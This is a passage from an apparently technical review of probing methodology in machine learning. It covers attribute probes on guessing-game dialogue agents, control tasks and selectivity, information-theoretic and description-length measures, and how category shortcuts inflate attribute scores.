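GDSE-SL's accuracy on games about unfamiliar categories rose from 22.3% to 39.9% with these vectors, but its abstract F1 fell by 3.7 points. It also won fewer games about familiar objects, which Suglia, Vergari and colleagues attribute to the extra loss terms disturbing the training schedule for asking and guessing.

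This result does not fit well with the assumption in *CompGuessWhat?!* that an agent that has learned to represent attributes should also cope with unseen objects. The agent coped much better with them, but its abstract attribute score fell, probably because the module changed the candidates' vectors while the probe reads the dialogue state. Higher attribute scores are evidently not necessary for playing better with new objects.

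The rise in accuracy came partly from better guesses and partly from better answers by the Oracle, which also used the new vectors. The old Oracle has no embedding for a category it has never seen. Suglia, Vergari and colleagues examined 50 games about unfamiliar objects by hand. In these games, GDSE-CL's old Oracle answered "no" 88% of the time, compared with 51% for the new one.

### What the Oracle can answer from a picture

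The Oracle provides a more direct test of colour and shape, because it has to answer questions about them. Suglia, Vergari and colleagues compared several versions on human questions. All of them received the question and the object's box:

| Question type | Category (%) | Picture of the object (%) | Both (%) | Imagination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 67.48 | 66.86 | 65.27 | 68.62 |
| Shape | 68.42 | 69.08 | 60.34 | 69.08 |
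| Colour | 61.83 | 67.25 | 59.14 | 67.64 |
| Texture | 70.08 | 68.30 | 65.76 | 69.86 |
| Size | 60.14 | 65.09 | 59.08 | 62.65 |
| Broad kind ("Is it an animal?") | 97.09 | 88.94 | 96.19 | 90.05 |
| Object ("Is it the dog?") | 88.82 | 80.48 | 86.32 | 82.32 |

The paper's text gives the imagination version's gains over the category version as 1.34 points for location, 5.81 for colour and 2.52 for shape. Only the colour figure matches the table, which lists gains of 1.14 for location and 0.66 for shape. The table's gain for size is 2.51, so the text probably mislabels the size result as shape.

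Most of the gain on colour comes from having the picture, since the version with plain picture features scores only 0.4 points lower than the imagination version. Surprisingly, an Oracle with both the category and the picture does worse on colour than an Oracle with either one alone. De Vries and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the overall error rate. When they added the picture to the question, category and box, errors fell from 17.2% to 16.1% on the training games but rose from 21.5% to 22.1% on the test games. The network apparently used the picture to fit its training examples without learning anything that carried over to new ones. This supports the view that category labels hinder these networks from learning from images.

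The module's benefit for colour is less clear with unfamiliar objects. According to the paper's text, the imagination agent's Oracle answered 63.36% of 88 colour questions correctly. In the appendix, however, the row with 88 questions is for the old agent, at 63.64%. The imagination agent's row shows 14 correct answers out of 24 (58.33%), which is too small a sample to show a difference in either direction.

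### How missing labels lower F1

Suppose 100 objects in the test set are metal but the annotators labelled only 50 of them. A perfect probe flags all 100. The scoring counts 50 true positives, 50 false positives and no false negatives, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. In general, if a fraction c of the true cases have a label and no label is wrong, a perfect probe gets:

F1 = 2c / (1 + c)

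By this formula, a perfect probe would match GDSE-SL's situated score of 47.6 if the annotators had recorded 31% of the true attributes. Nobody knows the actual percentage, but it is probably well below 100%, because people describing a photograph mention only some of what they see.

Missing labels also affect the probe's training. If a random 40% of the metal objects are labelled as metal, a probe that recognises metal perfectly will learn to give every metal object a probability of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it then classifies nothing as metal and F1 is 0, whereas a threshold of 0.3 gives a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57. Missing labels and a poorly chosen threshold can therefore produce a low score even when the agent's state separates metal from everything else.

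Missing labels are less likely to lower the scores for abstract attributes. If the norms omit teeth for cats, the label is missing for every cat in both the training and the test games. The probe can learn that cats have no teeth, and the scoring will count this as correct. The score is then an inaccurate measure of knowledge about cats, but it isn't necessarily low. Gaps in the labels are therefore a better explanation for low situated scores than for low abstract ones.

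Matching boxes adds more errors. According to the appendix of *CompGuessWhat?!*, if an object's box fails the overlap test of 0.5, the procedure accepts the largest Visual Genome box that overlaps it by more than about 0.05, provided the two category names share enough words. If two apples lie side by side with slightly overlapping boxes, one could get the other's colour. If an object fails both tests, every colour or material the probe predicts for it counts as an error, even if the photograph plainly shows that the prediction is right.

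### Rare attributes, thresholds and dialogues

Suglia and colleagues kept abstract attributes only if they occurred at least 100 times, but kept situated attributes that occurred as few as two times. If an attribute that occurs twice appears in the test set, the probe has at most one training example, so no agent could score well on it, however good its hidden states. Belinkov notes that few studies have looked at how the size and composition of the probing data affect the results, so there is no general correction.

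With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a probe would probably miss many attributes, giving high precision and low recall. GDSE-SL's printed figures for situated attributes show the opposite, with a precision of 44.0 and a recall of 58.3. But these two columns may be swapped, as they seem to be for the random baseline. If so, the precision is 58.3 and the recall is 44.0, which is the pattern a threshold that is too high would produce. Rerunning the released probes would show which figure is the precision and which is the recall.

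A linear probe also misses information that the agent encodes nonlinearly. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher but ranked the representations in much the same order. If that holds here, using a linear probe lowers the scores without changing which agent scores highest.

GDSE-SL's attribute scores are low even though the probe is applied to states from human dialogues, which identify the target more reliably than the agent's own. The difference between human and generated dialogues therefore cannot explain the low scores. Even with human dialogues, the Guesser picks the wrong object 37% of the time. In those games the state may describe another object, and an accurate probe would predict that object's attributes instead of the target's. Scoring the games with right and wrong guesses separately would show how much of the low F1 comes from failing to identify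 the target.

### Checks that tell the causes apart

Most of these explanations predict different results for a few simple experiments. Suglia and colleagues ran some of them:

| Check | What it helps to establish | In the 2020 study? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the text encoder | what the words provide without the picture | yes |
| Probe features of the whole photograph | what the scene reveals without the dialogue | yes |
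| Give the probe only the true category | how high the abstract score could go with perfect recognition of the category | not reported |
| Probe features of the target's part of the picture | whether the attribute is visible and its labels are usable | not reported |
| Probe the candidates' vectors | whether the agent keeps the attribute outside the dialogue state | not reported |
| Train on a quarter, half and all of the games | whether the probe needs more examples | not reported |
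| Lower the threshold | whether the probe ranks objects well but flags too few | only 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 |
| Relabel a sample by hand | how many apparent errors are correct | not reported |

Belinkov calls an upper bound of this kind a skyline, and recommends setting one along with a lower bound. The *CompGuessWhat?!* study had good lower bounds but no skyline, so it compared its scores with 100. Suppose a probe that receives only the true category scores 95 on abstract attributes. GDSE-SL's 59.9 would then mean that its state doesn't identify the category well enough, or doesn't do so in a form that a linear probe can read. If the category probe scored 62, GDSE-SL would be close to the limit, and the researcher should look for the fault in the labels, the rare attributes or the threshold.

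For colour and material, a probe on the object's image features gives a baseline for the probe on the dialogue state. If the image probe reaches an F1 of 0.8 for "white" and the dialogue-state probe reaches 0.4, the labels are good enough and the agent has failed to carry the information into its state. If both reach 0.4, the fault could lie in the image features, the labels or the probe, and the next steps would be to plot a learning curve and relabel some examples.

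Relabelling needs only a modest sample. A researcher could take 100 objects that the probe flagged as white but the labels did not, and look at the photographs. If 40 of them are white, about 40% of the apparent false positives are correct, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Correcting recall also requires a sample of the objects that the probe did not flag, because some of those will also be white but not labelled as white. The released dialogue states are enough for the category check, the learning curve and the lower thresholds, but relabelling also requires the photographs.

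## How powerful to make the probe, and which controls to run

The probes in the 2020 guessing-game study were linear, so they may have missed attributes that the dialogue state encoded nonlinearly. Small neural networks would be less likely to miss these, but a powerful enough network can learn to compute an attribute from other information in the state. Its score would then reflect what the probe learned as much as what the agent encoded.

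### An attribute that a linear probe can't read

Suppose every object in a scene is either black or white, and the agent's state has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the last question was "Is it white?" and 0 if it was "Is it black?". The second is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no.

| Question | Answer | State | Is the target black? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it black? | no | (0, 0) | no |
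| Is it black? | yes | (0, 1) | yes |
| Is it white? | no | (1, 0) | yes |
| Is it white? | yes | (1, 1) | no |

The target is black when exactly one of the numbers is 1, a pattern called XOR (exclusive or). A linear probe with weights u and v and constant c must give both black cases a positive score, so u + c > 0 and v + c > 0, which add up to u + v + 2c > 0. It must give both white cases a score of zero or less, so c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0, which add up to u + v + 2c ≤ 0. These two sums contradict each other, so no weights can fit all four cases. If the cases are equally common, the best linear rule gets three right, but a linear probe trained with cross-entropy does worse, giving every case a probability of 0.5.

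A network with two hidden units solves the problem. If the two numbers are x₁ and x₂, the units compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The output is h₁ − 2h₂, which is 1 in both black cases and 0 in both white ones.

However, the agent in this example has stored only a question and an answer, and the probe infers "black" from "not white". Whether the state counts as encoding the colour depends on how much inference we allow the probe to do.

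Real hidden states are often easier to separate than this. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that linear boundaries perfectly separated 17 parts of speech in the training vectors of four out of five language models. For the fifth, RoBERTa-large, a linear classifier still got 99.97% right. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares linear probes with two-layer networks for detecting misconceptions in the states of language models. The networks scored lower in 11 of 12 comparisons and never gained more than 0.012 in F1. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), non-linear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions.

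### Control tasks and selectivity

Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To measure the skill separately, they invented the control task. They tested it on parts of speech, using word vectors from ELMo, a language model released in 2018:

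1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. "Dog" might become a preposition.
2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, in the training and test data alike, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the random tags.
4. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

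The random tags follow no rule of grammar, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gains only 0.1 points on the real tags, but it learns the random ones almost as well. Cutting it to ten hidden units barely lowers its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

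A more powerful probe can still be worth using. In finding the word that another word depends on grammatically, a network with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the simpler probe. But the network's selectivity was −0.7, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes.

In the guessing game, the researcher can assign random labels to categories instead of words. Each of the 80 categories gets a random "yes" or "no" that applies to every object in it, so all microwaves get the same label. The share of positive labels should match that of the real attribute, because F1 depends on it. None of the baselines in the 2020 study, including the random one, assigns random labels by category.

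Low selectivity can come from the representation as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that got 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although other experiments in the paper pointed the other way. The paper traces the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can supply the random answers. If the vector clearly identifies the word, the probe only has to learn which tag goes with that word. Similarly, if an agent's state clearly identifies the category, random category labels would be easy to learn, and selectivity would fall because the agent encodes the category well. Selectivity is therefore safer for choosing between probes on one agent than for ranking agents.

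### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be simple. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty in bits before seeing the state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the black-and-white example, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour at first, and the question and answer together remove all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

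The average cross-entropy loss of any probe, in bits, is at least H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. They see no difference between a state encoding a property and a probe learning to predict the property from that state. They also object to penalising memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language.

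Pimentel and colleagues' argument also casts doubt on probing itself. According to the data-processing inequality, no calculation on an input can increase its information about a label. An agent calculates its dialogue state from the photograph and the dialogue, so the state can't contain more information about the target's colour than they do. If different inputs always produce different states, the state contains exactly as much information as the input. They prove this for BERT, a language model from 2018, and the sentences it reads. When this holds, a probe with unlimited power and data would do equally well on the agent's states and on the raw pixels and words, so its score would measure the information in the photographs and language rather than anything about the agent.

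Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from that ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and trained 50 networks for each estimate. BERT's vectors yielded more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was always below 9%. In Turkish the estimate was 4.2% lower than for fastText. BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information as fastText's, since the word itself can in principle be recovered from them, so the probes had missed some of it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should define and measure how easily a property can be extracted.

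Most probing studies want to know just that, and Alain and Bengio had already chosen linear probes for this reason.

### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by how far the states allow one to compress the labels. Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version called online coding, she sends them in blocks. The first block costs the same as random guessing. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this until Bob has everything:

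L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their states)

K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the total number of labels sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probability given by a probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. The sum runs over all blocks after the first. Voita and Titov send 0.1% of the data in the first block, then roughly double the total with each new block until the eleventh completes the dataset.

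Suppose two agents have played the same 80 games, and the blocks end at games 10, 20, 40 and 80. For a yes/no attribute, the first ten labels take 10 bits to encode. With the first agent's states, ten games are enough to train a probe that gives the right label a probability of 0.9. Each later label takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits, and the total is about 21 bits. With the second agent's states, the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.5 until it has been trained on 40 games, and 0.9 after that. The first 40 labels take 40 bits and the other 40 take 6, for a total of 46. An ordinary test of the final probes would show no difference between the agents.

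On ELMo's lowest layer, where each word has a fixed vector, a large network got 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Judged by accuracy, the vectors appear to encode random labels better than parts of speech. The description length, measured with the online code, is 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, which correctly ranks the real tags as easier to extract. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten different probe designs. Accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of them, and description length in none.

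When an attribute is rare, researchers should compare the probe's code length with that of a code based only on the attribute's frequency. Sending 38,901 yes/no labels without any model takes 38,901 bits. If 5% of the labels are positive, the frequency code takes about 11,100 bits, so a probe that learned only this frequency could seem to compress the labels by a factor of 3.5.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information itself. They consider intercepted messages in code. By the standard definition, the messages contain the enemy's plans in full, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing. Their measure therefore depends on a set V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes:

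I_V(R → T) = H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach with the state as input, and H_V(T | ∅) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | R) is ordinary mutual information.

In the black-and-white example, the best linear probe gives each colour a probability of 0.5 in every case, so the state contains 0 bits of linearly usable information about the colour. If the agent's next layer computes h₁ − 2h₂, a linear probe on that layer can recover the full 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit at both layers, so the processing has made the colour linearly readable without adding information about the object. This answers the objection of Pimentel and colleagues, because usable information can differ between an agent and its raw input even when mutual information can't.

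The measure is easy to estimate and doesn't require a threshold. If 20% of objects are white, a probe that always predicts this frequency has a loss of 0.72 bits per object. If a linear probe on the state has a held-out loss of 0.50 bits, the usable information is about 0.22 bits. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates become reliable as the sample grows, but more flexible sets of predictors generally need more examples.

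It makes sense, then, to call an attribute decodable only if a probe beats its controls, and to state which kind of probe was used. A linear probe is a good default because its result has a clear meaning, and a small network can serve as a check. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) recommends training probes over a range of sizes and tracking both accuracy and selectivity. If accuracy keeps rising while selectivity falls, the larger probes may be gaining from memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, also advises using the least powerful probe that works and reporting results across random seeds and data splits.

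### Other controls

A control task tests one alternative explanation for a high score, and others need controls of their own:

| Control | What the probe gets | What a clearly higher real score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Label frequency | no state, only how common each label is | success from guessing common labels |
| Shuffled labels | the real states with other examples' labels | chance, and some faults in the test procedure |
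| Control task | the real states with one random label per category | a probe that learns any list of categories equally well |
| Untrained network | states from an agent with random weights | success from the agent's architecture and input alone |
| Input only | words or image features instead of the state | an agent that makes the attribute no easier to read |

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. It gives each word a random tag, and memorising the tags helps on the test data because the same words occur there. Researchers often use the name "control task" for shuffled labels too, which don't measure this. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, gives each multiple-choice question its own random answer. Memorising those answers doesn't help with new questions, so even a very powerful probe should score at chance on them.

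Testing on new examples already exposes a probe that has memorised individual cases. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 network probes fitted their training data well, but on new data, 426 of them had the right answer among their top ten predictions less than 10% of the time.

Shuffling is still a useful way to see how much a score varies by chance, and it takes little compute. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses ten permutations, and for a yes/no property the average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

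A restricted shuffle, which shuffles labels only within groups, can test whether one particular clue explains a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. Shuffling the labels only among states from the same position preserves the link between position and label but breaks any other link between state and label. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. For a guessing-game agent, shuffling the "white" labels only among objects of the same category would test whether category alone explains the probe's success.

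A probe can score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe correctly identified 96.3% of parts of speech from an untrained network and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. The untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors, which account for much of its score. With a guessing-game agent, the researcher should likewise keep the pretrained image features and randomise only the layers that the game trained. Otherwise, a lower score on the untrained network might only show that the image features were useful.

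*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) uses an input-only baseline, a probe trained on weighted word counts from the prompt with the same cross-validation as for the hidden states. The 2020 study used GloVe and ResNet as its input-only baselines. The probes for the baseline and the hidden states should be of the same kind and limited in power, since a probe with unlimited power would in theory do equally well on both.

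### Colour, material and shape in vision-language models

In *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) used main and control probes to test for object attributes in eight models that take images and text. They built VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts hidden states from any layer of such models, and tested it on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Five sets of questions covered colour, material, number, shape and size, and a sixth contained yes/no questions. In one question, the model must name the colour of a small cylinder made of the same material as a big brown object.

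Each model received the picture and the question, and the states from its middle and last layers were averaged over all input positions. The probe, a network with 512 hidden units, learned to predict the answer from these averages, using 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing. The control probe had the same design but was trained on shuffled labels.

The results were clearest for colour, where the main probes did significantly better than the controls for all the models and in both layers. For Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o, the probes were almost perfect on many of the question sets, especially in the last layer. Probes on these two models and on InternVL also did well on material, number and shape. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the advantage over the control was small, though usually significant.

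The ranking of attributes needs some care because CLEVR has eight colours but only two materials and two sizes. Guessing therefore succeeds much less often for colour, which leaves the probe more room to beat the control. The probes also predict the answer to a question rather than an attribute of a marked object. By the last layer, a model that can answer the question may already encode the word "green", and a probe can decode that word without revealing how the model represents the cylinder.

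Sheta and colleagues treat a probe's advantage over the control as a sign that the model encodes relevant information, and no advantage as a sign that the probe relies on memorisation. The first inference is reasonable, but their control can't measure how much the probe computes itself. A probe with 512 hidden units might combine facts about the picture and the question that the model had kept separate, as the small network did in the black-and-white example. Running a linear probe and an input-only baseline on the same questions would help settle this.

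In simpler tests, probes also find colour in current models. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) trains a probe for each of six colours at the point where image features enter the language model. On new artificial pictures of the same kind, the probes were right 99.6% to 100% of the time for versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. The pictures were much simpler than the kitchen scenes in GuessWhat?!, but colour information clearly survived image processing.

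### What a null result means

When a probe does no better than its controls, the state may still encode the attribute. The probe's loss gives only a lower bound on how much information the state contains about the attribute, and that bound is zero bits if the loss is no lower than it would be when predicting from label frequencies alone. The state could then contain no information about the attribute, or complete information in a form the probe can't use. Barez and colleagues list inferring an attribute's absence from low probe accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing.

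A negative result shows only that this probe could not decode the attribute from this state with this much data. Changing the probe, the state or the amount of data can change the result. In the black-and-white example, replacing the linear probe with a neural network is enough.

In *Cosine Misleads*, linear probes for the model's answer beat the control by more than 25 percentage points at the position where the model produces its answer, but by less than 10 at a vector that the model feeds back to itself. The paper takes this as support for its claim that the fed-back vector has no structure specific to the answer, but the probes show only that a linear classifier could recover little about the answer from it. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* is more careful about its own probe comparison, warning that a larger probe or more data might reveal non-linear structure, and that a more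 powerful probe could also overfit its smaller dataset of 565 examples.

When a probe fails to find an attribute, a positive control can test whether it had too little training data. Suppose the probe fails to find "shiny", which has only 50 positive training examples. The researcher can choose an attribute that the probe does find in the same states, such as "is an appliance", and retrain the probe with only 50 positive examples of it. If the probe still finds appliances, 50 examples can be enough for some attributes, though "shiny" may need more if its pattern is harder to learn. The researcher should repeat this with several random samples and starting weights, because Zhou and Srikumar saw the accuracy of a single type of classifier vary by about 8% between training runs.

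A report of a negative finding should state the experimental conditions. For example, a researcher might write that a linear probe trained on 38,901 successful human games could not predict "shiny" from GDSE's dialogue state better than label frequency did. The experiment supports that claim, but not the much stronger claim that GDSE does not represent shininess.

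## Separating an attribute from the object's category

Abstract attributes follow almost entirely from an object's category. If a probe can identify the target as a microwave from the dialogue state, it will always predict "used to heat food" correctly, even if the state doesn't separately encode anything about heating or food. The probe will also outperform the label-frequency and shuffled-label baselines, so those controls can't detect the problem.

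### How a probe can become a lookup table

Suppose an agent's state consists of 80 numbers, one per category, with a 1 for the target's category and a 0 everywhere else. A linear probe could then learn these weights:

| Category | used to heat food | made of metal | has wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| microwave | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| oven | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| bicycle | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| teddy bear | −4 | −4 | −4 |

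In a game about a microwave, the zeros cancel every row except the microwave's. The sigmoid turns the score of 4 for "used to heat food" into a probability of 0.98, and the score of −4 for "has wheels" into 0.02. The probe is right about every attribute, but the agent supplied only the category, and the probe learned from its training labels that microwaves heat food.

Real states are less tidy, but a linear probe can do the same if each category has its own characteristic vector and none of the 80 vectors is a weighted sum of the others. A state of 512 numbers is large enough to allow this. There are then probe weights that produce any given pattern of "yes" and "no" across the categories, even a random one.

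Splitting the data by category removes this shortcut. If the training games contain no microwaves, the microwave's number is 0 in all of them, and the weights on that number never change during training.

### The abstract attributes of the guessing game

*CompGuessWhat?!* justifies its attribute test with the Characteristic Feature Hypothesis, a 1979 idea from psychology that people judge whether something belongs to a category by the category's defining features. But the guessing-game agents train with category labels, so a probe can infer these features from the category. Predicting the features would be a sensible test if an agent had to work out the category from them.

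A rough calculation estimates the score a probe could get from the object's category alone. On successful human games, which the probes also use, GDSE-SL's Guesser picks the right object 63% of the time. If the category fully determines an object's abstract attributes, looking up the attributes of the Guesser's chosen object would give an F1 of 1 in at least 63% of games, and an average over objects of at least 63 out of 100. The average would probably be higher, because a wrongly chosen object often shares attributes with the target. The probe on GDSE-SL's dialogue state scored lower, at 59.9.

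The comparison favours the lookup table because the Guesser receives the candidates' categories and bounding boxes, which the probe does not. Still, an F1 of about 60 on abstract attributes requires only an imperfect guess at the object's category.

### The earlier debate about word vectors

Researchers had the same problem when they probed word vectors for the properties of things. In 2015, Dana Rubinstein and colleagues found that the vectors predicted taxonomic properties, such as being an animal, better than other properties.

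Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, trained one linear probe for each of 775 properties, using 597 concepts and three sets of word vectors. For two of the sets, the median F1 was higher for taxonomic and functional properties than for perceptual ones (the 95% confidence intervals for the difference were about 8 to 24 points and 7 to 21 points). For the third set, the interval included zero. They saw the weak perceptual scores as a reason to train language systems on more than text. Many of the visual properties that scored well were parts, such as "has an engine", which in effect picks out vehicles.

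In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) built test sets to separate an object's properties from its category. They pointed out that a probe for wheels can succeed by recognising vehicles if the examples without wheels are all foods, animals and plants. They therefore looked for examples without wheels that resembled those with wheels. They collected words close to "car", "sledge" and "ship", and asked crowd workers which of the things had wheels.

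They also compared each probe with a method that uses only overall similarity. It averages the vectors of the known positive examples and counts the nearest few hundred words as positive. If the probe does much better, the vectors may encode the property separately from general resemblance. In the table below, the scores for always answering "yes" follow from the numbers of positive and negative examples:

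| Property | Overall similarity (F1) | Linear probe (F1) | Always "yes" (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| has wheels | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| is dangerous | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| used in cooking | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| made of wood | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| is red | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| is yellow | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Similarity is almost enough to identify things with wheels, because they resemble each other. Dangerous things are more varied, and include weapons, animals, drugs and diseases. For danger, the probe scores 25 points higher than similarity, but only 10 points higher than always answering "yes". Some of its individual answers are convincing, such as labelling the rhinoceros dangerous but not the giraffe or the zebra.

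Sommerauer and Fokkens suspected that the probe scored well on wood by learning to tell categories apart rather than detecting the material, since many of the examples not made of wood were animals and foods. They wanted to test the probe on categories left out of the training set, but had too little data to do this for most properties.

### Modern networks on unseen concepts

Oneata and colleagues had more data because they had used a language model to complete the McRae norms for 1,854 concepts. They represented each concept by one vector per network, which in language models was averaged over ten sentences containing the word and in networks that process images was averaged over the concept's photographs.

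They trained a separate linear probe for each attribute on four fifths of the concepts and tested it on the rest, rotating the test set and repeating the procedure with a new division. A probe might have to predict "has 4 legs" for dogs without having trained on dogs, so it couldn't use a stored entry for "dog". The score is F1 selectivity, here the average F1 minus the 11.4 points expected from label frequency alone:

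| Network | Type of training data | F1 selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | images and text | 50.1 |
| Gemma | text | 49.8 |
| CLIP (image part) | images and text | 48.4 |
| Swin-V2 | images | 47.0 |
| DINOv2 | images | 44.5 |
| GloVe | text | 39.1 |
| SigLIP, untrained | none | 15.4 |

A language model that has never processed an image comes within 0.3 points of the best network. The sentences it was given might have revealed the attributes, so Oneata and colleagues also used sentences that avoided naming them. In an otherwise identical comparison, the score fell only from 44.4 to 43.8. The untrained SigLIP presumably scores above zero because similar objects have similar colours and backgrounds in photographs, and some of that similarity remains after random processing.

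The gap between text and images also depends on the dataset. In a second test, the probes predicted people's average ratings, on a seven-point scale, of 155 concepts for 65 aspects of experience, such as brightness and pain. Gemma's typical error was 0.67 points and SigLIP's was 0.71.

Across the ten types of attribute in the norms, taxonomic, motion and taste attributes were the easiest to predict. Networks that process images, especially those trained with text as well, generally beat static word vectors such as GloVe on colour. They also did so on function and encyclopedic facts, which is more surprising, since a photograph of an object need not show what people use it for. Four attributes illustrate how much the scores vary:

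| Attribute | Swin-V2 | Gemma | CLIP (image part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| has 4 legs | 78.5 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| tastes sweet | 72.9 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| made of wood | 46.1 | 49.7 | 47.8 |
| is dangerous | 38.7 | 51.0 | 44.8 |

Sweetness isn't visible in a photograph, but it is one of the easier attributes for probes to predict from Swin-V2. Oneata and colleagues point out that everything labelled sweet is food, and networks can recognise food by sight. Context can also mislead probes. Those on both image networks predicted that a tablecloth has four legs, probably because a photograph of a tablecloth usually contains a table.

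### How far the scores follow broad categories

To see whether this was a general pattern, Oneata and colleagues measured how far each attribute coincides with one broad category, such as food or animals, by calculating the largest share of concepts with that attribute that belong to a single category. If 90 of 100 sweet things were foods and the other ten were drinks, the share would be 0.9. They then correlated this share with the probe's score across attributes.

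The correlation was highest for CLIP's image encoder (0.594), followed by SigLIP (0.561), Gemma (0.543) and the untrained SigLIP (0.339). Squaring 0.594 gives 0.35, so overlap with one broad category statistically accounts for about a third of the variation in CLIP's scores.

This doesn't prove that the probes work by recognising categories. Attributes confined to mammals, for example, may be easier to predict because mammals share visual features relevant to the attribute itself. But the measure can miss a category shortcut. If half the objects with an attribute are vehicles and half are tools, the share is only 0.5, although a probe could still do well by recognising vehicles and tools.

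Subtracting a random baseline does not solve this problem. In *Where meaning lives*, a study of word properties such as emotional tone, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) warn that linear probes may exploit correlated properties, and they subtract the score obtained with shuffled values. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the correlated property. If a probe predicts sweetness by recognising food, it will fail on shuffled labels, so subtracting that score removes none of the advantage it gains from recognising food.

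Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) tested the shortcut directly with the same norms in *Not All Splits Are Equal*. A random split can put cups in the training set and mugs in the test set, so the probe may be tested on a concept very similar to one it was trained on. The researchers compared random splits with holding out whole broad categories, of which there were 53. Cups and bins, for instance, are both containers, so they had to stay on the same side of the split. As a compromise, the researchers also grouped concepts into about 100 clusters by their image vectors and held out whole clusters.

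| Network | Random split | Clusters held out | Broad categories held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 45.0 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| CLIP | 43.6 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| Swin-V2 | 43.2 | 34.3 | 25.1 |
| DINOv3 | 40.0 | 34.3 | 27.1 |
| *Correlation with broad category* | *0.37* | *0.12* | *0.06* |

The first four rows give F1 selectivity. With broad categories held out, SigLIP keeps 71% of its score and Swin-V2 keeps 58%, while the correlation almost disappears. A good part of the attribute information therefore carries over to unrelated kinds of object. The drop in score may overstate the role of the shortcut, because holding out categories also makes the task harder in other ways. For example, without mammals, a probe has to learn "has 4 legs" from chairs and tables.

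However, Fircă and colleagues dropped 66 of their 277 attributes because they could not divide them suitably between training and test sets. These probably included many of the attributes most closely tied to one category, so the average leaves out some of the worst cases.

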